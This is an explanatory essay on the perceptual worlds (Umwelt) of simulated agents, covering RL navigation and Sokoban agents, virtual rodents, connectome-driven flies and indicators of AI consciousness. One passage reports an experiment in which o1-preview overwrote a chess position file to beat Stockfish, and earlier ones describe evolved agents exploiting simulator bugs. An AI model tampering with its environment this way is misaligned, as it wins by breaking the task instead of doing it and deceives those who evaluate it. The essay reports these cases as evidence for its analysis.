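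The seekers broke no rule of their surroundings in these behaviours, which people call cheating. The only rules there are those the code carries out, and under them a box moves when an agent standing on it grabs it and pushes. The seekers violated only the viewer's idea of the scene. These cases are good evidence that agents adapt to the simulator's state and rules, even where a viewer would expect something else from the picture.

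Two other anecdotes in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* involve the computer's memory more directly. In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved software to brake aircraft landing on a carrier. Some solutions applied a force so large that the number could not be stored and rolled over to zero, which the program scored as a perfectly gentle landing. This depended on how the program stored numbers, but it would have happened on any machine using the same format, so the rollover was part of the rule by which the simulation's state changed.

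The second case did depend on the hardware. In the same year, students at the University of Texas at Austin entered programs in a tournament of five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One, an evolved neural network, learned to open with a move very far away. Its opponents enlarged their stored boards to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, forfeiting the match. They would not have crashed on a computer with enough memory.

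That network's moves did affect the computer's memory. But it received only the position on the board, so it could not register how much memory was left, and only the selection process responded to the wins. In Uexküll's terms, the memory may have been part of the network's effect world, but it was never part of its perception world, so no functional circle connected the network to the memory.

Some recent agents have much more direct access to the machine. In an experiment that Palisade Research published in 2025, language models had to beat Stockfish, a very strong chess program, and could type commands into the computer that ran the game. OpenAI's o1-preview sometimes opened the file that held the position of the pieces and overwrote it with a position that was hopeless for Stockfish. The forager would have similar access if it could read the list of coordinates and type a pellet next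 to itself. o1-preview could perceive and change the file, whereas the forager gets only the readings that the coordinates cause. Both agents are software, but they differ in what they can sense and do, as the tick and the walker do.

### Maps and plans inside trained networks

A critic could accept all this and still say that a trained network merely reacts to the numbers it receives. Researchers can test this by looking inside the network for information about things it is not currently sensing.

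In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to navigate virtual copies of real houses. Each agent's body was an upright cylinder that could move forward 25 cm, turn left or right by 10 degrees, or stop. Its only inputs were the goal's location and the changes in its own position and heading, with no vision or touch. The agents still reached the goal in 95.1 per cent of episodes in houses where they had never trained.

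The agents did this mostly by following walls, although they had no sensor that could detect a wall. An agent can work out that it has hit something when it tries to move forward and its position doesn't change as usual. The researchers trained a simple classifier to detect collisions from the network's memory, and it was right 98 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. For such an agent, a wall is a place where moving forward fails. Uexküll similarly described the objects in an animal's world by what the animal can sense and do.

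The memory also held information about the layout of the house. An agent without memory almost never reached the goal, and performance kept improving until the memory covered about a thousand steps. The researchers also copied an agent's final memory into a second agent, which they had trained to use it. Given the same journey, the second agent took shortcuts. On a scale where 100 per cent means always reaching the goal by the shortest path, the first agents scored 62.9 per cent and the second 85.0. With a blank memory, the second agents scored about 13 points lower, so only part of the gain came from the copied memory.

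Finally, the researchers trained another network to draw a floor plan from the agent's memory. The overlap between the drawn and true floor plans averaged 32.5 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent when the memory came from an untrained agent. The drawn plans were rough, and the drawing network had also learned what houses are usually like. The researchers found no conclusive evidence of such maps in agents that could see, perhaps because those agents had easier ways to solve the task.

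The memory answer fits this result poorly, because a floor plan has rooms and corridors, and the chips that store the virtual house are not laid out like that. The map fits the state, which specifies where a body can move, and the scene equally well, because both have the same walls in the same places. Since the virtual houses are copies of real ones, the map would even be roughly right about a building that someone could visit. So this experiment shows that an agent can keep track of more than its present readings, but not whether it is tracking the scene or the state.

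In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans rather than maps in an agent that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, a character pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight board. The character can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. Nobody had given the agent's network a model of the game or a procedure for planning.

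The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the network's internal activity. For each square, the probes predicted whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction. Together, the predictions often formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the agent had to wait five turns before its first move, which suggests that the network was still refining them.

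A probe might find a pattern that the network never uses, so the researchers also edited the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short one. They altered the activity for squares on the short route to mean "never", and marked the start of the long route with the appropriate direction. With these edits in the network's third layer, the agent took the long route in 98.8 per cent of cases, against 27.8 per cent for random edits of similar size. In levels where the routes were for a box, the figures were 80.6 and 4.1 per cent.

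This is stronger evidence than the maps, because changing the plan changed the behaviour. The agent can use the differences that its plan records, which is more than the formal definition of an Umwelt requires. The result also counts against Jaeger's remark that in a small world "everything and nothing is relevant". The Sokoban agent receives the whole board, as Jaeger says of algorithms in general, but its network marks some squares as part of the route and others as squares the agent will never use. Jaeger could reply that those squares are relevant only to a goal that people supplied, but that objection is about whose goal it is.

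A Sokoban board has hardly any scene apart from its state. The network receives an array with one set of symbols per square, and a box is a symbol that moves when the agent's symbol moves against it. The plan concerns pushes and squares, which are features of the state whatever machine runs the game. It does not depend on the boxes being in a warehouse, although "Sokoban" is Japanese for "warehouse keeper".

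### From the simulator to a robot

Robotics provides the best support for the view that a simulated agent meets the depicted scene. In *Learning Quadrupedal Locomotion over Challenging Terrain* (2020), Joonho Lee and colleagues at ETH Zurich trained a policy for a four-legged robot entirely in simulation. Like Wijmans and colleagues' agents, the policy had no vision. It relied on measurements of the robot's joints and movement. The simulated ground was rigid, but with no further training the policy walked a physical robot through mud, snow, rubble, thick vegetation and running water.

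If the policy had learned to deal only with a particular computer's memory, this success would be very hard to explain, because the robot ran no simulator and did not use the memory cells that had stored the simulated ground. The state answer can explain the result, because the simulator's equations relating forces to movement resemble those that govern real legs. The scene answer explains it even more simply, since the scene showed legs on rough ground and the policy could then control real legs on rough ground.

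Policies trained in simulation do not always work on physical robots. Kugele and colleagues cite a survey of 82 roboticists, many of whom saw a significant "reality gap" between simulators and the physical world. Some thought it was too wide to test their robots in simulation at all. Engineers often try to address this by varying friction, weight and other simulated properties between episodes, so that a policy doesn't depend on the quirks of one setting.

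The exploits in the previous cases are the skills that would fail to transfer to a physical robot. A soft robot that vibrates across a simulated floor would stay where it was on a real one, and a physical agent could not surf on a box by grabbing it. A test on a physical robot therefore distinguishes skills that depend on features the simulator state shares with the physical situation in the scene from skills that depend on features only the state has. The forager's walking probably belongs mostly to the first group, and its habit of eating by coming within half a metre belongs to the second.

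A policy trained in a simulator was not necessarily dealing with real ground there. A pilot can learn to land in a flight simulator, but she hasn't landed a plane until she flies one. Unlike the pilot, the policy has nothing that registers the change when it moves to a robot. The work of Rosas and colleagues on interfaces implies that the two situations would provide the same functional Umwelt if the sensor readings matched perfectly. The ground would still be rock in one case and numbers in the other, but the policy could not register or use that difference.

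### Worlds that a neural network generates

The forager's simulator keeps a list of objects and applies rules that people wrote. Some newer virtual worlds have no such list or rules. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 produces an explorable 3D environment from a short text description. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind's Genie 3 creates interactive 3D worlds that stay consistent*, the system generates 24 images a second, basing each on images from up to a minute earlier. The worlds stay consistent for several minutes. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) describes a successor that adds sound, more advanced physics and natural human motion. The sound addresses a small part of Kugele and colleagues' complaint that virtual environments cater only to vision.

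Agents can act in such worlds too. Google DeepMind's *SIMA 2* (2025) introduces a Gemini-based agent for 3D games, and the company has also tried the agent in worlds generated by Genie 3. SIMA 2 plays from the picture alone, which the games researcher Julian Togelius calls "hard mode" in *Google DeepMind is using Gemini to train agents inside Goat Simulator 3*.

SIMA 2's input is therefore the picture on the screen, which changes the answer in the first row of the table. If someone painted the pellets red, the forager would not notice, but SIMA 2 might stop looking for "the green ones". An ordinary game still draws the picture from a list of objects, so the game's state explains why a pellet reappears when the agent turns round.

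In a generated world, the state consists largely of earlier images, or whatever the network has extracted from them, together with the network's fixed weights. A pellet in Genie 3 is a pattern in the recent images, with no coordinates that a programmer could look up. The network can use images from the last minute, which is 1,440 images at 24 a second. If the agent looks away for longer than that, none of those images contains the pellet, and the network generates something plausible, which may or may not be a pellet in the same spot.

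A generated world satisfies Chalmers's list less fully than the forager's world did. A generated pellet exists while it is in view, and it affects what the agent does. But whether it goes on existing depends on how recently someone looked at it, so it is not fully independent of its observers. The 18th-century philosopher George Berkeley held that for ordinary objects, to be is to be perceived. His claim is nearly true of a stone in Genie 3, though it is a strange thing to say about a real one.

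Jaeger's small worlds are harder to find in a system like this, but in one sense his point still holds. Every image has a fixed number of pixels, each with a limited range of colours, so the set of possible images is finite, and someone chose the format in advance. A generated world also fits his account, which allows a small world to be astronomically vast and its contents to be fixed only implicitly, by correlations in the training data.

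But the limit now excludes very little, since the possible images include every photograph that anyone could take at that resolution. More importantly, problems in a generated world are often not well defined. In the forager's arena, a pellet is either behind the agent or not, but in a generated world there may be no fact about what is behind a closed door until the agent opens it and the network produces the next image. An agent there has to act on information that is scarce, ambiguous and sometimes misleading, which is how Jaeger describes a *large* world.

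A generated world still lacks anything that could correct the network. If an agent in Genie 4 winds a pocket watch and waits, the network can show the watch stopping after a day or after a year, because there is no spring inside it that determines which. An agent with a physical watch can time how long it runs and learn something that wasn't in anyone's data.

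## What simulated animals can show about perception and experience

The forager is an invented creature, and its gait wouldn't be mistaken for a real animal's. Some researchers have instead copied particular species, giving a simulated body the proportions of a rat or connecting it to the wiring of a fly's brain. These simulated animals can move so convincingly that viewers believe they perceive and even feel as real animals do. Judging whether the movement supports either belief requires knowing which parts of the simulation came from the animal and which parts people added or trained.

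### A trained network in a rat's body

Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019), in *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent*, built a simulated rat in the physics engine MuJoCo, based on measurements of laboratory animals. A neural network controls 38 independent movements of its joints and tendons. The network receives a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels from a camera on the rat's head, along with the joint angles, the body's acceleration, which way is up and whether the paws are touching anything.

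A single network learned to control a simulated rodent in four tasks. The rodent had to run along a corridor and jump over gaps, collect blue orbs in a maze, climb out of a hilly bowl, and tap an orb twice with a forepaw. The second tap had to come 800 milliseconds after the first, give or take 100. The input didn't name the task, so the network had to identify it from the picture.

The rodent's rewards depended only on the tasks, not on whether it moved like a rat. It still reared, climbed and spun, and it galloped at a real rat's stride frequency, although its exact movements were different. The researchers then examined the network with methods neuroscientists use on brains. Activity in one part, the core, typically changed over one to ten seconds and seemed to reflect the task and the reward. Activity in the layers closer to the output changed within fractions of a second and followed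 the rodent's movements.

They also held some units at a constant level to see what would go wrong. Doing this to 64 units in the last layer disrupted a spinning jump the rodent used to reach orbs. When they did it to units in the core, the rodent could still jump but sometimes missed the orb.

The virtual rodent has an Umwelt in the functional sense, because it can see an orb and use what it sees to reach it. Its body is similar to a rat's, but its Umwelt is not, because what Uexküll called the perception world is very different. Real rats rely heavily on smell and on their whiskers, while the virtual rodent cannot smell or hear and has no whiskers. Merel and colleagues point this out, and add that its vision is very unlike a rat's.

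### Predicting activity in a real rat's brain

A later version of the virtual rat learned differently, by imitating real rats. Harvard Gazette's *Want to make robots more agile?* (2024) describes how a team from Harvard and Google DeepMind recorded the rats' movements in detail, then trained a network to produce the forces that would move the simulated body along a given path. Neuroscientists call this kind of calculation an inverse dynamics model, and many think brains do something similar when a person reaches for a cup. The trained network could also imitate movements that were not in its training data.

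The team then compared the network's activity with recordings from the rats' motor cortex and part of the striatum, a deeper brain region that helps to control movement. *Embodied sensorimotor control* (Almani, Lazzari and colleagues, 2025) reports that the network's activity fitted the recordings better than alternative models in which a neuron's activity represents some feature of the movement, such as the angle of a joint.

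In *Author Correction* (2025), Aldarondo, Merel and colleagues reported that a bug had removed some of the electrical spikes from their data. With the bug fixed, the predictions cover 1,788 neurons in the striatum and 1,095 in the motor cortex, up from 732 and 769. The conclusions stayed the same, and the effects were about as large as before.

The match is impressive because the network learned from the rats' movements, not from their brains. It suggests that the network and these brain regions solve a similar problem, which is how to move a body of that shape. It is much weaker evidence about perception. A real rat may turn because it smells food or hears a noise, but the virtual rat turns because the rat in the recording did, and the simulation need not contain any food or noise.

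*MIMIC-MJX* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster, open-source successor to this training method. The network's encoder compresses the next few poses from a recording into a short list of numbers. Its decoder combines this list with information from the body's sensors to produce the next command. On new recordings, the median distance between points on the simulated rat and their targets was about 7 mm. The training clips lasted only five seconds, but in about 83 per cent of runs the simulated rat was still following its recording after two minutes.

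Zhang and colleagues call the compressed list the "motor intention". During imitation, the list only summarizes where a real rat went next, so the name isn't evidence that the simulated rat wants to go somewhere. They also froze the decoder and trained a new network to send it lists for tasks such as climbing out of a bowl. In that setup, the direction of travel does depend on the agent's own readings. The closest match to a rat's brain was therefore in the simulated animal whose route was supplied from outside, and that similarity doesn't automatically carry over when another network chooses the route.

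### A fly's wiring in a simulated fly

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fruit fly that walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, walks on and eats. Its movements depend partly on a model of a real fly's *connectome*, the map of the neurons in its brain and the connections between them. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) puts the model at about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* gives over 125,000 neurons.

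The loop from sensing to movement has four steps.

1. An event in the simulated world, such as a leg touching sugar, activates the neurons that respond to that event in a real fly.
2. The program calculates how the activity spreads through the connectome. Each model neuron adds up its inputs, which gradually leak away, and fires when the total reaches a threshold.
3. The program reads the activity of a few output neurons, mostly "descending" neurons that carry signals from the brain towards the body. It converts this activity into simple commands, such as to turn left or walk faster.
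4. The body moves for 15 milliseconds, which changes what it senses, and the loop starts again.

Eon combined parts that other researchers had already published, and only some of them come directly from flies.

| Part | Taken from flies | Added, trained or set by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Body | Shape from an X-ray scan, with 87 joints | Physics computed by MuJoCo |
| Brain | The wiring | Simplified neurons, with the type of each connection inferred |
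| Taste and touch | Which neurons respond to sugar or to a touch on the antennae | How strongly each event activates them |
| Vision | Wiring of the pathway that detects motion | Settings tuned so that the network performs a visual task |
| Commands | Which neurons influence turning, walking, grooming and feeding | How much each neuron changes the movement |
| Walking | The movements of real flies, as a pattern to copy | Controllers trained to imitate them |

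Eon Systems compares the output neurons to a car's steering wheel and pedals, which let an observer predict a lot about the car without modelling the engine. The connectome affects when the fly turns, grooms or eats, while trained controllers work out how the legs move. So the realistic walk, which probably impresses viewers most, is poor evidence that the brain model is accurate.

Eon acknowledges several gaps in its model. A real fly has more than a thousand descending neurons, and the program uses only a handful. The model neurons lack much of the detail of real ones, and the model has almost no learning, hormones or internal states such as hunger. Engineers chose by hand how strongly the brain and body affect each other, and a step of 15 milliseconds may be too slow for some behaviours. An approaching dark object activates the right escape neurons in the brain model, but the simulated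 body doesn't yet flee. Eon also says its results do not prove that wiring alone is enough to reproduce everything a fly does.

The simulated fly's visual model covers tens of thousands of neurons, and their activity feeds into the rest of the brain, but Eon calls this activity somewhat "decorative" because it hardly affects what the fly does. Sugar and dust belong to this fly's functional Umwelt, but most of what its eyes detect does not, because the fly makes no use of it. Counting the neurons that respond to a scene would therefore greatly overstate the extent of the fly's world.

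The simulated fly also shows little sign of an Umwelt in the significance sense. A hungry real fly responds to sugar differently from a well-fed one because only the hungry fly needs it. The simulated fly has no hunger, so eating banana slices does not benefit it, just as eating pellets did not benefit the original forager.

### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, Brunton, Abe and colleagues at the University of Washington posted *The digital sphinx*, a paper that shows how little a realistic walk can prove. Like Eon, they simulated a fly's body and controlled it with a connectome, but their connectome came from *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a tiny worm with 302 neurons and no legs.

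The fly's body had 148 sensors, which measured the angles of its legs and body and how fast these were changing. The researchers connected these sensors to the worm's 82 sensory neurons at random, regardless of whether a given neuron normally detects touch, chemicals or something else. Signals spread through the worm's wiring to its motor neurons. An artificial neural network called the motor decoder then converted their activity into commands for the 42 actuators in the fly's legs.

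The researchers trained only the motor decoder and left the strengths of the worm's connections unchanged. They used deep reinforcement learning, with Zhang and colleagues' software, and rewarded the decoder for matching the recorded leg movements of real flies. The resulting walk was highly realistic in both its joint angles and the coordination of the six legs.

Brunton and colleagues call their combination of a worm's neural network and a fly's body "biologically meaningless". Worms wriggle rather than walk, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs alone than the worm has neurons in total. They think a network with random connections would have worked just as well as the worm's, because all the learning took place in the decoder. They warn that a model can behave like an animal without working like one. Even if the brain and body models are both accurate, we learn nothing from combining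 them if the link between them is unrealistic.

In The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Benjamin Cowley says that anyone who claims a connectome produces some behaviour should check whether a randomly connected network produces it too. In the same article, Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus suggests that a random network might also have made Eon's fly walk. He says nobody can tell whether Eon's model is any better than a random network, because the company hasn't published the details. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, partly agrees and says the fly is not "a full blown copy".

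The sphinx doesn't show that the fly's wiring does nothing in Eon's model, however. By Eon's account, engineers used published findings to decide which neurons trigger which behaviour, whereas the sphinx's decoder could learn any connection that helped. (The two sources describe Eon's training differently. The Transmitter says that the company used deep reinforcement learning to join the parts, and Eon says that it used imitation learning for the controllers. Both could be true, since the sphinx learned to imitate flies through reinforcement learning.)

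A fair test would scramble the connections in Eon's brain model and leave everything else unchanged. If dust still led to grooming and sugar to feeding, the wiring would explain neither. If both stopped, the wiring would matter for choosing between behaviours, although the walk would still come from the trained controllers. Before Eon added a body, the brain model alone had already reproduced the neural responses for grooming and feeding, which is some evidence of this kind.

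The sphinx also shows that a simulated body can move like an animal without perceiving like one. It senses only the position and movement of its own body, so it can't detect food, light or an approaching shadow. Its surroundings can affect it only by pushing on its body or legs. Its functional Umwelt therefore contains hardly anything except its own limbs, though someone who saw it walk might imagine that it perceives the sights and smells a fly would.

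### Why imitation is weak evidence of experience

When people conclude from an animal's behaviour that it feels something, they normally assume that nobody designed the behaviour to look that way. But for the 2024 rat, the sphinx and the walk of Eon's fly, researchers recorded real animals and trained a network to reproduce their behaviour. The training is enough to explain the resemblance, so it gives no extra reason to think that the copy has experiences, even if the original does.

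The 2019 rodent is a slightly better case, because nobody trained it to move like a rat. But an animal's stride frequency depends on the size and shape of its body, and the rodent's designers had copied those. Its gallop shows that a body can shape behaviour in ways that nobody specified, but this is a fact about mechanics.

One could argue instead from how the fly's brain model works. Under Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance, a sufficiently detailed functional copy of a conscious fly would also be conscious. By Eon's own description, its model is far less detailed than that, and scientists disagree about whether real flies are conscious.

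### Agency and embodiment as indicators of consciousness

In *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, Butlin, Long and colleagues (2023) assess AI systems by how they work rather than how they behave, because these systems can learn to mimic people and animals. They derive a list of 14 "indicator properties" from the leading scientific theories of consciousness, which rest mostly on research with humans. They think a system with more of these properties is more likely to be conscious. Two of the properties are especially relevant to simulated bodies.

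A system meets the *agency* indicator if it learns from feedback and selects its outputs so as to pursue goals. The indicator counts for more if the system can respond flexibly to competing goals, as an animal does when it is both hungry and thirsty. Butlin and colleagues exclude thermostats by requiring that the system's outputs affect its later inputs and that it has *learned* which outputs serve its goals. A program that only labels photographs doesn't qualify, because its label for one photograph doesn't affect which one comes next. Reinforcement learning is enough for the basic form of agency, as it is in Butlin's own account of goals, so the trained forager probably qualifies.

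An agent does not need a body. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go, pursues a goal and can predict the results of its moves, but it has no position in space and no limbs to coordinate. When an animal turns its head, the whole scene shifts in a predictable way, which the animal can use to tell its own movement from movement around it. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that keeping track of how one's actions affect one's perceptions is part of having a perspective on the world.

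A system meets the *embodiment* indicator if it has a model of how its outputs affect its inputs, including some systematic effects, and uses this model in perception or control. For example, an animal can predict where its paw should be halfway through a step and correct the step if the paw is somewhere else. The forager's policy has no memory, so it can't compare what it senses now with what it expected, and the forager almost certainly doesn't meet the indicator.

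This definition does not require a physical body, and Butlin and colleagues say explicitly that a system controlling a virtual avatar can qualify. They compared three systems. The first, PaLM-E, is a language model that also takes in images. Its developers used it to plan a robot's actions while a separate network controlled the motors. The second is the 2019 virtual rodent. The third is DeepMind's AdA ("adaptive agent"), which controls a simple avatar in a simulated 3D world and can learn new tasks there about as quickly as people do.

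| System | Body | Agency | Embodiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM-E with its robot | Physical | Doubtful, because its parts learned to imitate people and not from their own successes and failures | Doubtful, because training never exposed it to the effects of its own outputs |
| Virtual rodent | Simulated | Yes, through reinforcement learning | Possible, but it may not have needed a model of its own body |
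| AdA | Simulated | Yes, through reinforcement learning | Perhaps the most likely of the three, because it learned to make predictions from its past inputs and outputs |

The only system with a physical body has the weakest claim to embodiment when embodiment is defined by what a system has learned about its own actions. This is nearly the reverse of Emmeche's view that a simulated robot is certainly not embodied.

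The verdict on the rodent is uncertain. Its network has memory, so it could have learned to predict what its movements would do, but training may never have given it a reason to separate its own effects from other changes. Nothing in its surroundings moved by itself, and it could perhaps have solved all four tasks by combining a few standard movements. Researchers could test whether it separates the two by pushing it in mid-gallop and checking whether activity in the network differs between the push and a stride. Wijmans and colleagues' blind agents, which detected walls from failed steps, have arguably passed a simple test of this kind.

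Butlin and colleagues concluded in 2023 that no existing AI system was a strong candidate for consciousness, but they saw no obvious obstacle to building systems with most or all of the indicators. Even a high score would concern Umwelt in the experiential sense, not directly in the significance sense. Butlin and colleagues point out that a system could have experiences that feel neither good nor bad, although they suspect that conscious agents would usually have both good and bad feelings, since agents have to evaluate their options.

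### The assumption that computation is enough

The method rests on *computational functionalism*, the view that performing the right computations is both necessary and sufficient for consciousness. On this view, a theory that identifies the right computations in human brains also applies to a program. If the view is false, a program could have all 14 indicators and experience nothing. Butlin and colleagues find it plausible to differing degrees, but they adopt it as a working hypothesis mainly because it makes the study of AI systems relevant to the question.

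The assumption that only computation matters shapes the indicators as well as the conclusions drawn from them. It implies that two systems performing the same computations must be equally conscious, whatever surrounds them, so an indicator can't depend on anything outside the system. That is why the embodiment indicator requires a system to model how its outputs affect its inputs, but doesn't require that the outputs really do affect them. A system cut off from any world would count as embodied if it happened to receive the inputs its model predicted. Such a system would have no functional circle in Uexküll's sense.

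For the same reason, Butlin and colleagues left self-maintenance off the list. They describe a system that acts to keep an "energy measure" from falling too low but would go on existing even if the measure fell to zero. Two foragers could have the same policy and the same energy level in their observations, even though the program will delete only one of them at zero. Until their energy reaches zero, the two perform identical computations, so on this view they must be equally conscious. Anyone who thinks, with Jonas, that consciousness depends on having something to lose will reject the method regardless of its results.

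Other critics reject it on different grounds. Searle denies that running a program is ever enough for a mind. Supporters of integrated information theory hold that consciousness depends on a system's physical causes and effects, not on the program it runs. Butlin and colleagues leave that theory out because it conflicts with their assumption. Seth's biological naturalism would exclude the rodent and AdA, whatever their networks had learned, because they are not alive.

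Butlin and colleagues also report Godfrey-Smith's argument about scale. Molecules in water are constantly in random motion, and cells use this motion to keep themselves going. Godfrey-Smith thinks self-maintenance is feasible only under such conditions. He concludes that an artificial system could resemble an organism only in broad outline, and that this would not be enough for consciousness. A more detailed simulation would not answer this argument, because the argument is about which similarities matter, and a simulated molecule is still a set of numbers that a computer updates.

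Ranking AdA above PaLM-E as a candidate for experience assumes that computation is what counts, so anyone who doubts that assumption should have less confidence in the ranking. Comparing the networks is still useful to them, because it can help show whether a simulated animal can tell its own movements from other changes. That is a question about the animal's functional Umwelt, and the answer doesn't depend on whether computation is enough for experience.

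### Meeting a creature in its own world

*Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (Shanahan, 2024) draws on Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy rather than a list of indicators. On this account, words such as "pain" and "aware" get their meaning from how people use them with one another. People learn these words among others who look at the same things, pass each other objects and flinch at the same hot stove. Shanahan concludes that talk about consciousness has meaning only insofar as it relates to what is public, including bodies, brains and behaviour.

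He illustrates this with the octopus. Divers have spent years following octopuses and handing them unfamiliar objects, and scientists have studied their nervous systems. A review for the British government found with high confidence that octopuses met seven of its eight criteria for sentience. In 2022 a new law recognized them as sentient, without anyone experiencing what an octopus experiences.

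Before asking whether a strange being is conscious, Shanahan asks whether people could "engineer an encounter" with it. Suppose explorers find a plain white cube on the Moon. It does nothing, but scientists discover that heat moves inside it in a pattern that amounts to a computation. They eventually identify two connected processes. One simulates a space full of objects that obey some kind of physics, and the other controls one of those objects, as a policy controls a body. Engineers then add another object to the simulated space and steer it from outside, which lets a person meet whatever lives there.

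The creature in the cube is an agent with a simulated body. Shanahan thinks a person can encounter such a creature in a virtual world, using a headset or just a screen and a game controller. In his view, an encounter makes the creature a candidate for consciousness but doesn't establish that it is conscious. He denies this status to a chatbot that only exchanges text, because nobody can share a world with it.

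He also expects a candidate to behave purposefully. It should respond to the variety of things around it, including new ones, and still reach its goals when someone interferes. The forager would do poorly. It would turn if a visitor dropped a pellet nearby, but it would walk straight into a wall she put up because its sensor would not register the wall. Eon's fly would not react to a hand coming down on it, because its escape response isn't connected to its body. The tick might not impress a visitor much either, since it will drink warm liquid through an artificial membrane.

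A simulated animal can also mislead the people who meet it. Someone who spent an hour with the sphinx might well start talking about it as an insect. Shanahan answers that how a thing works is public too, and that people revise their attitudes when they learn about it, just as they stop worrying about a scream once they learn it was a recording. A description of the sphinx's motor decoder could have the same effect. He stresses that opinion may never settle, and that agents built on language models would be especially strange to meet, because a visitor could rewind them to an earlier moment and the encounter could go differently.

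The most disputable part of Shanahan's view is that nothing remains to be discovered once people have examined a creature's behaviour and mechanism and agreed on how to talk about it. Uexküll would have objected, since he thought each animal has a world of its own that an outside observer can only try to reconstruct. Butlin and colleagues also usually write as though there is a fact about whether a system is conscious, even if it may be hard to find. On their view, the question about the rodent may already have an answer that nobody knows, whereas on Shanahan's it has no answer yet.

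A virtual world probably also cannot be shared in every way that matters. A visitor with an avatar can look at the same orb as the virtual rodent, move the orb and see the rodent follow it, which gives her good grounds for saying that the rodent notices it. But Shanahan's description of a shared world includes touching something hot and understanding another's pain because one has felt the same. A fire in the maze would not burn the visitor's hand, and a designer would have to decide whether it affected the rodent. People could learn from such encounters to talk about what a simulated animal perceives long before they had any grounds for saying that it suffers.
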